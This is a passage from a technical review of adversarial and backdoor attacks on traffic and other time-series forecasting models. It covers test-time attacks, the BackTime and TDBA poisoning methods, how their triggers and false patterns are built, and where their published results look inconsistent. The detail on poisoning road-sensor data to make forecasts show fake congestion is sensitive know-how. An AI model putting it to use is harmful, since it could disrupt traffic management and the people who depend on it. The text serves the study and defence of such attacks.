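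With the deterministic attack, changing one other customer's data raised the error for the untouched customer by 20%, from 0.285 to 0.341, and changing five customers' data raised it by 102%. The probabilistic attack was stronger, raising the error by about 215% when five customers' data were changed. Results were weaker on road traffic, where changing one or three series with the deterministic attack slightly reduced the error, and only changing five clearly raised it.

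Another experiment shows that the attack depends on links inside the model. The researchers designed changes to customer 5's history to damage a single-series model's forecast for that customer. They then fed the altered history into DeepVAR and measured the error in its forecast for customer 1, which rose from 0.288 to 0.322. Changes designed for DeepVAR raised the error to 0.390, an increase three times as large.

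The paper proposes two defences. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages the resulting forecasts, which keeps precisely chosen false values from having their full effect. Mini-max training alternates between improving a simulated attacker and training the forecaster to withstand it. The table gives the error on the electricity data under the probabilistic attack.

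| Other series changed | No defence | Randomized smoothing | Mini-max training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.291 | 0.224 | 0.234 |
| 1 | 0.436 | 0.594 | 0.494 |
| 3 | 0.725 | 0.458 | 0.808 |
| 5 | 0.914 | 0.928 | 0.527 |
| 7 | 0.999 | 1.010 | 0.616 |
| 9 | 1.032 | 0.892 | 0.647 |

Mini-max training helps when the attacker changes five or more series, but does worse than no defence when the attacker changes one or three. Smoothing shows no consistent pattern. The standard deviations reach 0.37, so some of these differences may be noise.

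Smoothing also guarantees that, for $d$ series and noise level $\sigma$, an attack of total size $\|\delta\|$ can shift any predicted probability by at most $\sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|/\sigma$. With ten series and $\sigma=0.1$, this limit exceeds 1 once the attack's total size passes 0.032. The guarantee is uninformative above that size because no probability can shift by more than 1.

### What a backdoor adds

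A test-time attacker can only use the links that the model learned from clean data. A backdoor attacker can also influence the weights to create a link that the data do not support. In the three-sensor example, poisoned training could produce a unit at B that stays at zero for ordinary readings from A but responds strongly to the trigger, much as ReLU blocked the disturbance of 10 and passed the one of 30. Weak links between variables in a benchmark therefore offer less protection against a backdoor than against a test-time attack. The architecture still limits the attacker, since training cannot make PatchTST carry a signal between variables or make a two-layer model with a fixed graph carry one across three links.

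A backdoor also lets the attacker choose the shape of the forecast, because the model has been trained on thousands of examples to produce it. Liu, Liu and Jiang's attack tries to make the forecast as wrong as possible, and the attacker does not choose how it goes wrong. Some test-time attacks do aim for a particular result. The electricity attack aimed to halve or double the forecast for one hour, and Zhang's pushes predicted speeds down towards a jam. But the attacker must then find false readings that produce the desired forecast in a model that was never trained to produce it.

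A backdoor attacker also does most of the work in advance. Once the backdoor is planted, the attacker only needs to insert a fixed trigger or run a small trigger generator. The attack by Liu, Liu and Jiang instead requires a new series of gradient calculations for each new history, using the victim model or a substitute, and an estimate of the newest readings. The backdoor attacker may still have to change about as many readings. A four-step trigger at 92 PEMS04 sensors changes 368 readings, while altering all 12 steps at a tenth of the PEMS-BAY sensors changes about 390.

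### Backdoors in models that use a road map

Nobody seems to have published a backdoor attack on a traffic forecaster that uses a road graph. It is less clear whether anyone has tried one on crowd-flow models or on weather models that use a grid.

Yang and colleagues survey backdoor attacks on graph networks, with a focus on vehicles and roads, but the attacks they describe mainly change a class label or a predicted link. In one of these attacks, the trigger is a small group of added nodes, and a backdoored network with k layers assigns the attacker's label to every node within k links of the trigger. An attack on a forecasting model could use the same rule to decide where to place its trigger.

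In the survey's hypothetical traffic example, an attacker adds false pulses of traffic to the training data and changes the congestion label to "free-flow". The pulses consist of eight evenly spaced groups of vehicles that recur every two minutes over three cycles. When the pulses appear later, the system shortens the green light and a queue builds up. This trigger would not work on the PEMS benchmarks, because their five-minute totals would merge pulses two minutes apart.

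There is a similar gap in federated learning, where several organisations train a shared model by exchanging parameter updates but not their data. Road authorities in neighbouring cities might train a forecasting model this way, and one dishonest participant could then poison it for all of them. *Bkd-FedGNN* (2023) benchmarks such attacks on graph networks, but it covers only node and graph classification. No equivalent benchmark seems to exist for road-traffic forecasting.

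In the main forecasting attacks, the attacker uses a graph to prepare the attack. Lin and colleagues generate triggers with one, and Xiang and colleagues use one to choose which variables to poison. Most of the attacked models receive no map of the links between sensors, so the results do not show how well a trigger would spread along fixed road links, or whether its side effects would be concentrated near the poisoned sensors, where an operator might notice them.

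## BackTime: the first backdoor in traffic forecasts

At the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2024, Lin and colleagues presented BackTime, an attack that works entirely through a poisoned data file. The attacker decides which variables to target, what shape the false forecast should have and how much of the data to alter. BackTime then determines which time steps to alter and what values to write there.

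The trigger goes into the target variables themselves. In symbols, with a four-step trigger $g_t$, a seven-step pattern $p$ and a set $S$ of target variables, the edit at each chosen timestamp $t$ is

$$X[t-4:t,\,S]\leftarrow X[t-5,\,S]+g_t,\qquad X[t:t+7,\,S]\leftarrow X[t-5,\,S]+p,$$

where $a:b$ means rows $a$ to $b-1$. Suppose that $t$ is 8:00 and that a sensor counted 200 vehicles at 7:35, the last reading before the trigger. A trigger of +10, −15, +12, −7 makes the next four readings 210, 185, 212 and 193. The pattern then replaces the seven readings from 8:00 to 8:30, for example with a cone that rises from 200 to 240 and comes back down.

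### One training problem inside another

The attacker needs triggers that work on the finished model, but the finished model depends on the triggers in the file it learned from. Lin and colleagues therefore write the attack as two nested problems. With $\tilde H_t$ and $\tilde F_t$ for the history and future in the poisoned table,

$$\min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\beta(t)\,\ell_{\text{atk}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\tilde H_t),\tilde F_t\big)\Big]$$

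$$\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\ell_{\text{cln}}\big(f_\theta(\tilde H_t),\tilde F_t\big)\Big],\qquad \|g\|_\infty\le\Delta_g,\quad \|p\|_\infty\le\Delta_p.$$

The condition on $\theta^*$ describes the victim, who trains the model normally on the whole poisoned table. The top line describes the attacker, who looks for triggers that bring the trained model's forecasts close to the pattern. The weight $\beta(t)$ is the soft identification described earlier, so it counts only windows that contain the complete trigger.

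The last two conditions keep each trigger step within 0.2 standard deviations of the last clean reading and each pattern step within 0.4. For a sensor with a standard deviation of 100 vehicles, the limits are 20 and 40 vehicles. They do not restrict how far the new values can be from the readings the attacker overwrites. If traffic at the sensor rose from 200 at 7:35 to 260 at 8:00, a pattern value of 205 at 8:00 is within the limit but 55 vehicles below the true reading.

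An exact solution would require the attacker to fully train a forecaster for every candidate set of triggers. BackTime instead uses one surrogate model and alternates between improving the surrogate and improving the triggers. Before this starts, the attacker has to decide where in the table to put the triggers.

### Choosing the moments to poison

BackTime puts triggers at the timestamps that an unpoisoned model forecasts worst. This choice rests on an experiment with PEMS03, in which Lin and colleagues trained an unpoisoned model, sorted the timestamps by its error at each one, and divided them into ten equal groups. For each group, they made a separate poisoned dataset, with a weak fixed trigger (−0.05, 0.05, −0.05, 0.05) and a cone pattern at every timestamp in the group and in all 358 variables. They then trained a new model on each dataset.

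They then measured how far each attacked model's forecasts lay from the poisoned future, and subtracted the same distance for the clean model. The subtraction corrects for moments when the cone happens to resemble real traffic. The difference fell steadily from the easiest moments to the hardest, which means the attack grew stronger.

This result has at least two explanations. Hard moments may be easier to poison because the trigger has no strong prediction to override. But an absolute difference also tends to be larger for groups that start with a larger error. If poisoning halves the distance everywhere, a group that starts at 60 vehicles shows a drop of 30, while one that starts at 30 shows a drop of only 15. A relative measure would have distinguished between these explanations.

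This experiment also poisoned far more of the data than the actual attack did. It poisoned a tenth of all timestamps and rewrote eleven steps for each, which adds up to 110% of the rows in the training table, so some edits must have overwritten others. The number of triggers that stayed intact could have differed between groups.

In the actual attack, the attacker first trains the surrogate on clean data, then selects the 3% of timestamps where its error is highest. In traffic data, these are probably busy hours and disruptions, when higher traffic volumes allow larger errors. The backdoor is supposed to work at any time of day, but the training data may contain few examples of it at night.

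### What 3% of timestamps means

The training part of PEMS03 has about 15,700 time steps, so 3% is about 470. As on PEMS04, the edits could reach a third of the training time steps, which is almost 5,200 here. They apply to 30% of the variables, or 107 sensors.

The true share is probably lower, because the selection rule picks the timestamps with the worst forecasts, and these tend to be close together, so their edits are likely to overlap. Forecasts that start at 8:00 and 8:05, for example, share eleven of their twelve future steps, so if one is inaccurate, the other usually is too. The attacker could reduce the overlap by adding a minimum gap between timestamps, but the published algorithm mentions no such gap. A run of ten consecutive timestamps alters only 20 rows. If all 470 came in such runs, the attacker would alter about 940 rows, or 6% of the table.

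Overlap would also destroy most of the triggers. An edit at 8:05 overwrites everything an edit at 8:00 wrote except its first reading. If the attacker works through a run in time order, only the last trigger and pattern remain intact, which would leave 47 complete copies per sensor instead of 470. The amount of poison in BackTime's experiments could therefore be anywhere in a wide range, depending on how the code handles neighbouring timestamps.

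### Grouping sensors with similar rhythms

Lin and colleagues expect a trigger that works on one variable to work on similar ones, so BackTime first measures which target variables resemble each other. It applies a Fourier transform to each variable's full series, which expresses the series as a sum of cycles of different lengths. It keeps the 200 lowest frequencies as a list of features $z_i$ and passes them through a small neural network, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with two layers. The similarity of variables $i$ and $j$ is the cosine of the angle between the results:

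$$A_{ij}=\cos\big(\mathrm{MLP}(z_i),\,\mathrm{MLP}(z_j)\big).$$

The similarities form a graph with a weighted link between every pair of target variables. The weights don't depend on the road map, so two sensors at opposite ends of the Bay Area can have a strong link if both record the same morning and evening peaks. The graph stays fixed over time because the attacker wants to be able to activate the trigger at any moment.

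Low frequencies describe trends and regular cycles and leave out noise. How much a fixed number of them leaves out depends on the length of the series. The training part of PEMS03 covers about 55 days, so 200 frequencies capture cycles as short as roughly six and a half hours, including the daily rhythm. The training part of ETTm1, the transformer dataset, covers about 435 days, so the same 200 frequencies only capture cycles of about two days or longer and miss the daily rhythm. The graph matters less on that dataset, since 30% of seven variables is only two or three.

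### Writing the trigger

A graph convolutional network computes the trigger from the six readings before it. For a forecast at 8:00, the network takes the readings from 7:10 to 7:35. Liu and colleagues, who adapted this generator for their own attack, write a simplified version as

$$\hat g=A\,X^{\top}W.$$

Here $X$ holds the six readings of each target variable, $W$ turns those readings into the four steps of a trigger, and $A$ mixes the results across similar variables. BackTime itself uses two layers with 64 hidden units.

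The mixing makes the trigger at one sensor depend on recent traffic at the others. An attacker working in real time on PEMS03 would have to collect readings from all 107 target sensors up to 7:35, run the network, and then falsify four readings at each sensor, 428 in all.

Lin and colleagues found that the network kept enlarging its triggers, probably because forecasters learn large deviations more easily. Penalising size required a lot of tuning, so they imposed a hard limit with the tanh function, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1:

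$$g=\Delta_g\tanh(\hat g).$$

With a limit of 20 vehicles, a raw output of 0.5 becomes a change of 9.2 vehicles, an output of 1 becomes 15.2, and an output of 3 becomes 19.9.

Size is not the only thing that could give a trigger away. Real traffic counts jitter from one reading to the next, and a trigger that shifted four readings upwards together would look unusually smooth. BackTime therefore adds a penalty equal to the average, over triggers and variables, of

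$$\Big|\sum_{i=1}^{4} g_i\Big|.$$

The trigger +10, −15, +12, −7 sums to zero and incurs no penalty, while four steps of +20 incur a penalty of 80. The penalty forces the ups and downs to balance but does not guarantee jitter, since +20, +20, −20, −20 also sums to zero and is a single slow swing.

Together, the size limit and the penalty may restrict the generator's triggers more than its design suggests. The network tended to produce large outputs before the limit was added. If its outputs now reach the limit, a balanced trigger has two steps near +20 and two near −20, and only six such sequences exist. The triggers would then hardly depend on the traffic before them.

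### Alternating between surrogate and generator

The surrogate is FEDformer, a forecaster that does part of its work on the frequencies of the series. The attacker first trains it on the clean table, because Lin and colleagues found that the generator's performance fluctuated when it had to start with an untrained surrogate. After this warm-up and the selection of timestamps, every round of training has the same steps:

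1. The generator writes a trigger at each chosen timestamp, which gives a new poisoned table.
2. The surrogate trains on all windows of that table, as the victim's model will.
3. The surrogate's weights stay fixed while the generator changes its triggers to bring the surrogate's forecasts closer to the pattern. Its loss is the weighted squared distance from the pattern plus $\lambda$ times the zero-sum penalty.

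The constant $\lambda$ is 2,000 on the traffic and weather data and 5 on ETTm1. When training ends, the generator writes its triggers into the table one last time, and the attacker releases the file.

The third step tunes the generator to produce triggers that work on the current surrogate. It does not account for how a different trigger would change what a model learns from the file, which is central to the nested problem. The step therefore resembles a test-time attack on a half-poisoned model. A trigger could score well because it exploits a weakness particular to FEDformer, or because any forecaster can learn it easily. Only the second kind of trigger would help against a victim model with a different architecture.

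### Results on three forecasters

Lin and colleagues tested the poisoned files on FEDformer, the model the attacker had used, and on two others, Autoformer and TimesNet. Autoformer, like FEDformer, splits a series into trend and seasonal parts. TimesNet is less closely related to FEDformer and folds the series into a two-dimensional grid according to its main periods. All three models predicted 12 time steps from the previous 12.

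They compared BackTime with three simpler ways of making a trigger:

- *Random* draws one trigger from a uniform distribution within the size limit and reuses it at timestamps chosen at random.
- *Inverse* trains a FEDformer to run backwards in time, gives it the target pattern, and uses the history it produces as the trigger.
- *Manhattan* searches the training data for the stretch most similar to the pattern, measured by the sum of absolute differences, and copies the readings that came before it.

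Inverse and Manhattan may exceed the size limit, which gives them an advantage over BackTime. The table shows the target error for a cone-shaped pattern on the traffic datasets. The clean reference is the distance between an unpoisoned model's forecasts and the pattern.

| Dataset | Victim model | Clean reference | Random | Inverse | Manhattan | BackTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | TimesNet | 28.63 | 29.30 | 26.62 | 26.33 | 20.83 |
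| | FEDformer | 39.86 | 15.70 | 16.05 | 17.10 | 14.05 |
| | Autoformer | 38.38 | 20.98 | 20.55 | 22.13 | 17.68 |
| | Average | 35.62 | 21.99 | 21.07 | 21.85 | 17.52 |
| PEMS04 | TimesNet | 51.43 | 46.27 | 33.56 | 38.55 | 25.66 |
| | FEDformer | 44.75 | 16.67 | 20.52 | 25.89 | 25.92 |
| | Autoformer | 44.28 | 27.08 | 24.43 | 28.41 | 26.94 |
| | Average | 46.82 | 30.01 | 26.17 | 30.95 | 26.17 |
| PEMS08 | TimesNet | 55.66 | 39.18 | 37.20 | 31.00 | 27.60 |
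| | FEDformer | 27.83 | 31.35 | 28.03 | 18.47 | 16.59 |
| | Autoformer | 38.48 | 33.54 | 25.95 | 23.94 | 20.24 |
| | Average | 40.66 | 34.69 | 30.39 | 24.47 | 21.48 |

On PEMS03, BackTime had the lowest target error on every model and roughly halved the average distance to the pattern. On PEMS04, it only tied with Inverse. According to the appendix, BackTime did best on every model on PEMS03, PEMS04 and Weather, but on PEMS04 it did best only on TimesNet. The claim would be true of PEMS08, so the appendix may name the wrong dataset. The text also reports an average fall of 52.64% on PEMS08, but a fall from 40.66 to 21.48 is 47.2%.

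On non-traffic data, BackTime reduced the average target error from 94.43 to 15.49 on Weather, compared with 23.76 for the random trigger, and from 2.58 to 1.41 on ETTm1, compared with 1.53 for Inverse. Across five datasets and three models, BackTime had the lowest error in 12 of 15 cases.

Lin and colleagues give the height of the false surge only in standard deviations, so readers cannot tell from the table whether a target error of 17.52 vehicles is a small part of the surge or most of it. On PEMS03, this error is about as large as the models' ordinary forecasting error. A model that had learned the backdoor perfectly could do much better, because the surge pattern contains no noise.

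### What learning the trigger adds

Much of BackTime's effect does not require a learned trigger. On PEMS03, the random trigger cut the average error from 35.62 to 21.99, three quarters of BackTime's reduction. On PEMS04, Weather and ETTm1, the share was over 80%. A forecaster apparently learns to respond to almost any short sequence that reliably precedes the same shape. The exception is PEMS08, where the random trigger achieved less than a third of BackTime's reduction.

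The results on PEMS04 are odder. BackTime should have had its greatest advantage on FEDformer, because the attacker had tuned the triggers on that model, but it was the worst of the four attacks there, scoring 25.92 against the random trigger's 16.67. On TimesNet, which the attacker had never used, BackTime did better than the random trigger, scoring 25.66 against 46.27.

One possible explanation is that a fixed trigger is easier to memorise. FEDformer is trained on the same four offsets at every poisoned moment, whereas BackTime's triggers can vary with the traffic, so the model has to learn what they have in common. A trigger designed to push forecasts in the direction the attacker wants may help more against a model that is slow to learn a fixed trigger, as TimesNet seems to be. Another possible explanation is chance. The random trigger worked very well against FEDformer on PEMS03 and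 PEMS04, but on PEMS08 its error was higher than the clean reference. Lin and colleagues averaged three runs and reported no measure of spread, so we can't tell how much the results depend on chance.

Learned triggers have a clearer advantage in consistency. On PEMS04, BackTime's error ranged from 25.66 to 26.94 across the three models, while the random trigger's ranged from 16.67 to 46.27. On each of the five datasets, BackTime's worst result was better than every baseline's worst result. An attacker who releases a file without knowing who will train on it, or with what model, should care more about the worst case than the average.

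Even this advantage may not come from the trigger, because BackTime also poisons the hardest moments, while the random baseline poisons moments chosen at random. The paper's ablation study varies only the injection rates, so it doesn't measure what the selection of timestamps, the graph or the zero-sum penalty contributes. Some evidence on the graph comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who repeated the attack on PEMS03. They found that a single learned trigger, reused for every input, came within half a vehicle of BackTime (14.68 against 14.20), which suggests that tuning the trigger may matter more than adapting it to each input.

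### The clean reference and clean error

The large percentage falls depend on an unequal comparison, because Lin and colleagues gave triggered histories to the poisoned models but clean histories to the unpoisoned ones. A trigger changes a forecast even without a backdoor, because it overwrites the newest readings. Suppose traffic rises by ten vehicles per step from 200 at 7:35. A model given the true readings will forecast about 250 for 8:00, while the false pattern starts near 200. If a trigger holds the last four readings close to 200, an unpoisoned model will probably also forecast a lower value, closer to the false pattern.

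The proper control is an unpoisoned model given triggered inputs. The ten-group experiment includes this control but the main results do not, which may not matter much. The random trigger seems to have failed to plant a backdoor in TimesNet on PEMS03, and that model's error on triggered inputs was 29.30, close to the clean reference of 28.63. Overwriting four readings did not bring the forecast nearer the pattern in that case.

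On PEMS03, BackTime raised average clean error by only 5.6%, from 17.27 to 18.23. The random trigger raised it almost as much, to 18.05. A victim is unlikely to notice a rise this small without an unpoisoned version of the file to compare with, which they don't have.

On other datasets, clean error fell, which is harder to believe. The average on PEMS04 went from 24.34 to 22.60, but only because the unpoisoned FEDformer had an error of 28.83, while all four poisoned ones were between 17.95 and 21.51. The clean run probably trained badly. On Weather, TimesNet's clean error fell from 17.95 to 8.38, although the random trigger raised it to 21.73. Lin and colleagues count such drops as evidence that BackTime preserves accuracy, but false readings should not halve a model's error on real ones. Some other difference between the runs seems a more likely cause, and it could have affected the target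 errors as well.

BackTime does not report side error, so its results do not show whether the trigger disturbs the forecasts for the other 251 sensors on PEMS03. It could, because all three models combine information across variables.

### Other shapes and injection rates

Lin and colleagues also tried two other patterns on PEMS03, with TimesNet as the victim model. The cone ends at the level where it began, the upward trend ends higher, and the up-and-down pattern ends lower. The table lists the target errors.

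| Attack | Cone | Upward trend | Up and down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean reference | 28.63 | 29.32 | 33.09 |
| Random | 29.30 | 31.41 | 33.90 |
| Inverse | 26.62 | 30.12 | 23.14 |
| Manhattan | 26.33 | 24.70 | 29.88 |
| BackTime | 20.83 | 21.96 | 20.96 |

BackTime's error hardly changed with the shape, while Inverse and Manhattan each did well on one of the new shapes and poorly on the other. The random trigger failed on all three shapes. However, this was the victim model on which the random trigger was weakest, and the same test on FEDformer might have shown a much smaller gap.

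The paper also gives root mean squared errors for this test, which weight large misses more heavily. BackTime with the cone has a root mean squared error of 30.94 and a mean absolute error of 20.83, so the size of the misses had a standard deviation of about 23 vehicles, more than their mean. The forecasts therefore followed the pattern closely at some times and sensors and missed it badly at others. Some of that spread must come from the difference between busy and quiet roads.

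All three patterns start by rising. Lin and colleagues expect that inverted patterns would give similar results, but they did not test this. The two directions are not quite equivalent for traffic, because a count cannot fall below zero. If a road carries ten vehicles at night, an attacker can add a false surge of 40 to the record but not a dip of 40.

In the test of injection rates, also on PEMS03, the attack became stronger as the share of poisoned timestamps grew, and it still worked at 1.5%, or about 235 timestamps. As the share of target variables grew, the attack first became stronger and then weaker. Lin and colleagues suggest that more target variables supply more poisoned data but also make the relations between variables harder for the generator to learn. The measurement changes too, because target error is averaged over the target variables, and a larger set includes different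 sensors.

### Dependence on a complete, well-timed trigger

BackTime needs the whole trigger to reach the model. Lin and colleagues note that a missing reading could stop the model from recognising the trigger, and they leave triggers that still work when only part of them arrives to future research. This could matter because road sensors fail and communication links drop out. On PEMS03, all 428 false readings would have to arrive. The training windows with partial triggers might help the backdoor work when a few readings are lost, but Lin and colleagues did not test this.

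The attack also lacks control over timing. It places the false pattern directly after the trigger so that the model learns the two as one sequence. As Liu and colleagues point out, the pattern must then start immediately after the trigger and at the same step in every target variable. An attacker who can falsify readings only until 8:00 cannot make the forecast show a surge that begins at 8:25, or one that reaches a side road ten minutes before the motorway.

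## TDBA: choosing when in the forecast the false pattern appears

Liu and colleagues published the temporally decoupled backdoor attack (TDBA) in the proceedings of the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in March 2026. For each forecast, the attacker chooses when the false pattern should start in each variable and encodes that choice in the shape of the trigger.

Liu and colleagues motivate the attack with an example from the evening rush hour. The attacker inserts the trigger at about 18:00 and wants the forecast to show false congestion starting at different times in different places. On the main highway out of the city, it should start at about 19:00. On the side roads that drivers use as detours, it should start at about 18:30, so that they already look blocked when the highway does. Around metro stations, it should start at about 20:30, to coincide with passengers arriving after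 the rush.

Their traffic experiments cannot produce any of these delays. A forecast of twelve five-minute steps made at 18:00 ends at 18:55, so a seven-step pattern has to start by 18:25 to fit. The scenario would need a longer horizon, such as the 96 or more steps that Xiang and colleagues use. The scenario also treats congestion as a rise in the series, but the PEMS data are counts of passing vehicles, which can fall when traffic is stuck.

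### One delay per sensor

TDBA writes the trigger into the target variables just before the forecast origin $t$, as BackTime does. It then gives each target variable $s$ its own offset $\Delta_s$ and places the pattern that many steps into the future:

$$X[t+\Delta_s:t+\Delta_s+7,\;s]\leftarrow b_s+p_s,$$

where $b_s$ is the local traffic level and $p_s$ the pattern. (The published formula omits $b_s$, but its size limits only make sense if $p_s$ is a deviation from some level.) Any readings between the trigger and the pattern keep their true values.

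With a seven-step pattern in a twelve-step horizon, the offset can be any whole number from 0 to 5. If the forecast starts at 8:00, the pattern can start at any five-minute step from 8:00 to 8:25. BackTime's standard attack sets every offset to zero. For 107 target sensors on PEMS03, there are $6^{107}$ combinations of offsets, or about $10^{83}$, so the model cannot memorise them and has to learn how a trigger relates to the offset at each sensor.

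The model has fairly few examples to learn from. Liu and colleagues poison 3% of timestamps and choose a new random 30% of the variables each time. On PEMS03, that gives each of the 358 sensors about 141 false patterns, or about 23 for each start position if the offsets are evenly spread. What the model learns from one sensor can apply to others, which probably makes the task manageable.

Delaying the pattern may also make the false forecast last longer. BackTime's false forecast may fade after one update, because its later training windows have part of the surge in their history. With an offset of 5, the training windows from 8:00 to 8:25 all contain the trigger followed only by true readings, with the whole pattern still ahead. The history in a live attack also contains the trigger followed only by true readings, so the false surge could last through five forecast updates without further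 tampering, although the experiments do not test this.

### Putting the delay into the trigger

The trigger generator needs the chosen offsets as an input. TDBA supplies them as a position code, which spreads a total weight of 1 over the possible start positions $d$ and puts most of it near the chosen one:

$$K[d,s]=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(d-\Delta_s)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),\qquad d=0,\dots,5.$$

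The constant $Z$ makes the weights add up to 1, and $\sigma$, which sets the width of the bell curve, is 1 in all the experiments. Three of the six possible codes are:

| Chosen offset | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (8:00) | 0.570 | 0.346 | 0.077 | 0.006 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 2 (8:10) | 0.054 | 0.243 | 0.401 | 0.243 | 0.054 | 0.004 |
| 5 (8:25) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.006 | 0.077 | 0.346 | 0.570 |

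Neighbouring offsets have similar codes, so the generator tends to give them similar triggers. If the victim model's response to a trigger is slightly off, the pattern is therefore more likely to appear five minutes late than twenty. *GridTroj*, the power-grid attack in *Mind the Intention*, uses an almost identical code.

TDBA comes with two generators. The graph version extends BackTime's simplified formula with a second term:

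$$\hat g=AX^{\top}W+AK^{\top}V.$$

The first term comes from BackTime, where $A$ mixes information between similar variables. The new matrix $V$ converts the position codes into changes to the four trigger steps. In this formula, the only possible benefit of smoothing the code is easier training, because a plain marker with a 1 at the chosen position and zeros elsewhere would allow exactly the same triggers, with different values in $V$.

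Because $A$ also mixes the position codes, sensors with similar daily rhythms may get similar triggers even when the attacker wants very different delays, unless training makes $A$ more selective. Suppose two sensors have a similarity of 0.9, and one should show the surge at 8:00 and the other at 8:25. Each receives its own code plus 0.9 times the other's, so the two mixtures differ by only a tenth as much as the original codes.

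The graph version also limits trigger size with softsign, $x/(1+|x|)$, instead of tanh. With a limit of 20 vehicles, a raw output of 3 becomes 15 under softsign and 19.9 under tanh. Liu and colleagues made the change to get smoother and less conspicuous triggers. It should also help the trigger carry information, since fewer of its steps have values near the limit.

The reverse version is the backwards forecaster described earlier, with time markers and the position code as extra inputs. It receives five true future readings that a live attacker would not have, which could make both the target error and the side error look lower than they would be in a live attack. The side error could be affected because training rewards the generator for accurate forecasts at the untouched steps, and the generator can put information about the true values at those steps into the trigger.

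### What the generator learns from

BackTime's soft identification gives a training window more weight when more of the pattern lies ahead. TDBA multiplies that weight by a penalty on delay:

$$\beta=\mathbf{1}[\text{whole trigger in history}]\cdot\frac{\text{pattern steps ahead}}{7}\cdot e^{-\lambda\Delta}.$$

The formula contains a single delay $\Delta$, although each variable has its own. The penalty favours early patterns even though the attack is designed for late ones, but without it late patterns would count for more. The weights of the windows around one trigger would then add up to 4 at an offset of 0 and to 8.1 at an offset of 5, where six windows have the whole pattern ahead of them. A $\lambda$ of about 0.14 would make the two totals equal, and a larger one would shift training towards the early patterns that BackTime could already produce.

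The loss then treats attacked and untouched parts of the forecast separately:

$$L_{\text{atk}}=\sum\big(\beta\,L_{\text{tp}}+\lambda_{\text{cln}}L_{\text{cln}}\big).$$

Here $L_{\text{tp}}$ is the average squared error where the pattern should appear, $L_{\text{cln}}$ is the average everywhere else, and $\lambda_{\text{cln}}$ sets the balance between them. Averaging the two separately matters because the attacked part is small. On PEMS03 it covers 749 of 4,296 forecast values, so a single average would give it a weight of only 17%. An added penalty on the trigger's squared size replaces BackTime's zero-sum penalty.

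### Target errors

Liu and colleagues used the same three victim models as the BackTime experiments (TimesNet, FEDformer and Autoformer), with FEDformer again as the surrogate. The table shows target errors for the cone pattern, averaged over the three models.

| Dataset | Random | Manhattan | BackTime | TDBA, reverse | TDBA, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 13.42 | 7.39 | 23.22 | 3.48 | 3.68 |
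| PEMS03 | 23.26 | 18.61 | 22.04 | 19.72 | 17.21 |
| PEMS04 | 32.04 | 38.54 | 30.75 | 27.40 | 27.85 |
| PEMS08 | 27.33 | 32.58 | 25.10 | 17.79 | 17.52 |
| ETTh1 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 2.74 | 2.22 | 2.90 |

One of the two TDBA versions has the lowest error on every dataset. The average given as 17.21 is probably a mistake, since the results for the three models (18.63, 17.06 and 16.94) average 17.54. The ranking is the same with either number.

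The versions are less consistent individually. On ETTh1, the graph version does worse than BackTime. On PEMS03, the reverse version does worse on all three victim models than Manhattan, which merely copies readings from the training data. When the false pattern was an upward trend instead of a cone, the reverse version's error on PEMS03 with Autoformer was 23.33, compared with 20.04 for BackTime. The graph version's error was 17.70, almost the same as Manhattan's 17.73.

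### A test that BackTime could not pass

BackTime doesn't take the offset as an input, so Liu and colleagues trained a separate BackTime attack for each offset. Each attack used its offset for all variables and timestamps. They evaluated every method on the same poisoned test set, in which each variable has a random offset, and averaged BackTime's results over its separate attacks. An attack trained to produce the surge at 8:10 was therefore scored against patterns starting anywhere from 8:00 to 8:25, and its offset was right about one time in six.

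To see how large this effect is, suppose traffic is flat, the pattern adds 10, 20, 30, 40, 30, 20 and 10 vehicles, and every offset is equally likely.

| Forecast on triggered input | Target error |
|---|---|
| No surge at all | 22.9 |
| Perfect surge at one fixed offset, averaged over the six possible choices | 13.0 |
| Average of the six possible surges | 9.7 |
| Perfect surge at the requested offset | 0 |

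Even a BackTime backdoor that worked perfectly would have an error of 13.0. That is higher than the error of a model that had been trained on the trigger with all six offsets, could not distinguish them, and always predicted a low, broad hump. The model with the random trigger seems to have been trained this way, since the same perturbation was paired with different positions. This may be why simple baselines beat BackTime in some rows.

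Much of TDBA's lead over BackTime therefore comes from the design of the test. The comparison shows that BackTime cannot place the pattern at a chosen time, which TDBA was designed to do. But it gives little evidence that TDBA plants the pattern more accurately once the timing is right. Testing that would require evaluating each BackTime attack at its own offset.

The original BackTime results, with no delay, offer a rough substitute. On the same three models, BackTime's average target error was 17.52 on PEMS03, 26.17 on PEMS04 and 21.48 on PEMS08. The better TDBA version's errors were 17.54, 27.40 and 17.52, respectively. Nguyen and colleagues replaced one of the three models and obtained a lower BackTime error of 14.20 on PEMS03. So on traffic data, TDBA seems to place a pattern at a chosen moment about as accurately as BackTime places it at a fixed one. This added control is useful, but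 the improvement is smaller than it appears in the table. On weather data, however, BackTime's original error was 15.49, so wrong timing cannot explain the gap between BackTime and TDBA's 3.48.

The Autoformer result on PEMS03 does not fit this explanation well. BackTime's error rose only from 17.68 in the original test to 18.28 in the test with random offsets. If most of the patterns were in the wrong place, the error should have risen more, as it did on the other two models (from 14.05 to 20.02 and from 20.83 to 27.82). Chance differences between training runs may have hidden a larger increase.

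Where Manhattan works well, it is a better baseline for TDBA than BackTime is. Compared with Manhattan, TDBA roughly halves the error on Weather, but on PEMS03 the graph version of TDBA lowers the error by only about one vehicle per step.

### Side errors

Liu and colleagues report how much the trigger disturbs the rest of the forecast, which the BackTime paper does not. On PEMS03, this side error is 18.49 for BackTime, 18.46 for the graph version and 17.51 for the reverse version. On Weather, the figures are 11.39, 11.59 and 14.46, so the reverse version's low target error there comes with a larger error in the rest of the forecast. Manhattan disturbs traffic forecasts least, with a side error of 14.73 on PEMS03.

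These averages would barely change if the pattern spilled past its edges. Of the 3,547 untouched values in a PEMS03 forecast, only 535 belong to attacked sensors, and the other 3,012 come from sensors without a trigger. If a blurred surge added ten vehicles of error to each of those 535 values, the side error would rise by only 1.5.

The graph version's side error on PEMS08 is uncertain. Its clean and side errors there, 18.32 and 18.46, are identical to those for PEMS03, so they are probably a copying error.

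### Does the position code matter?

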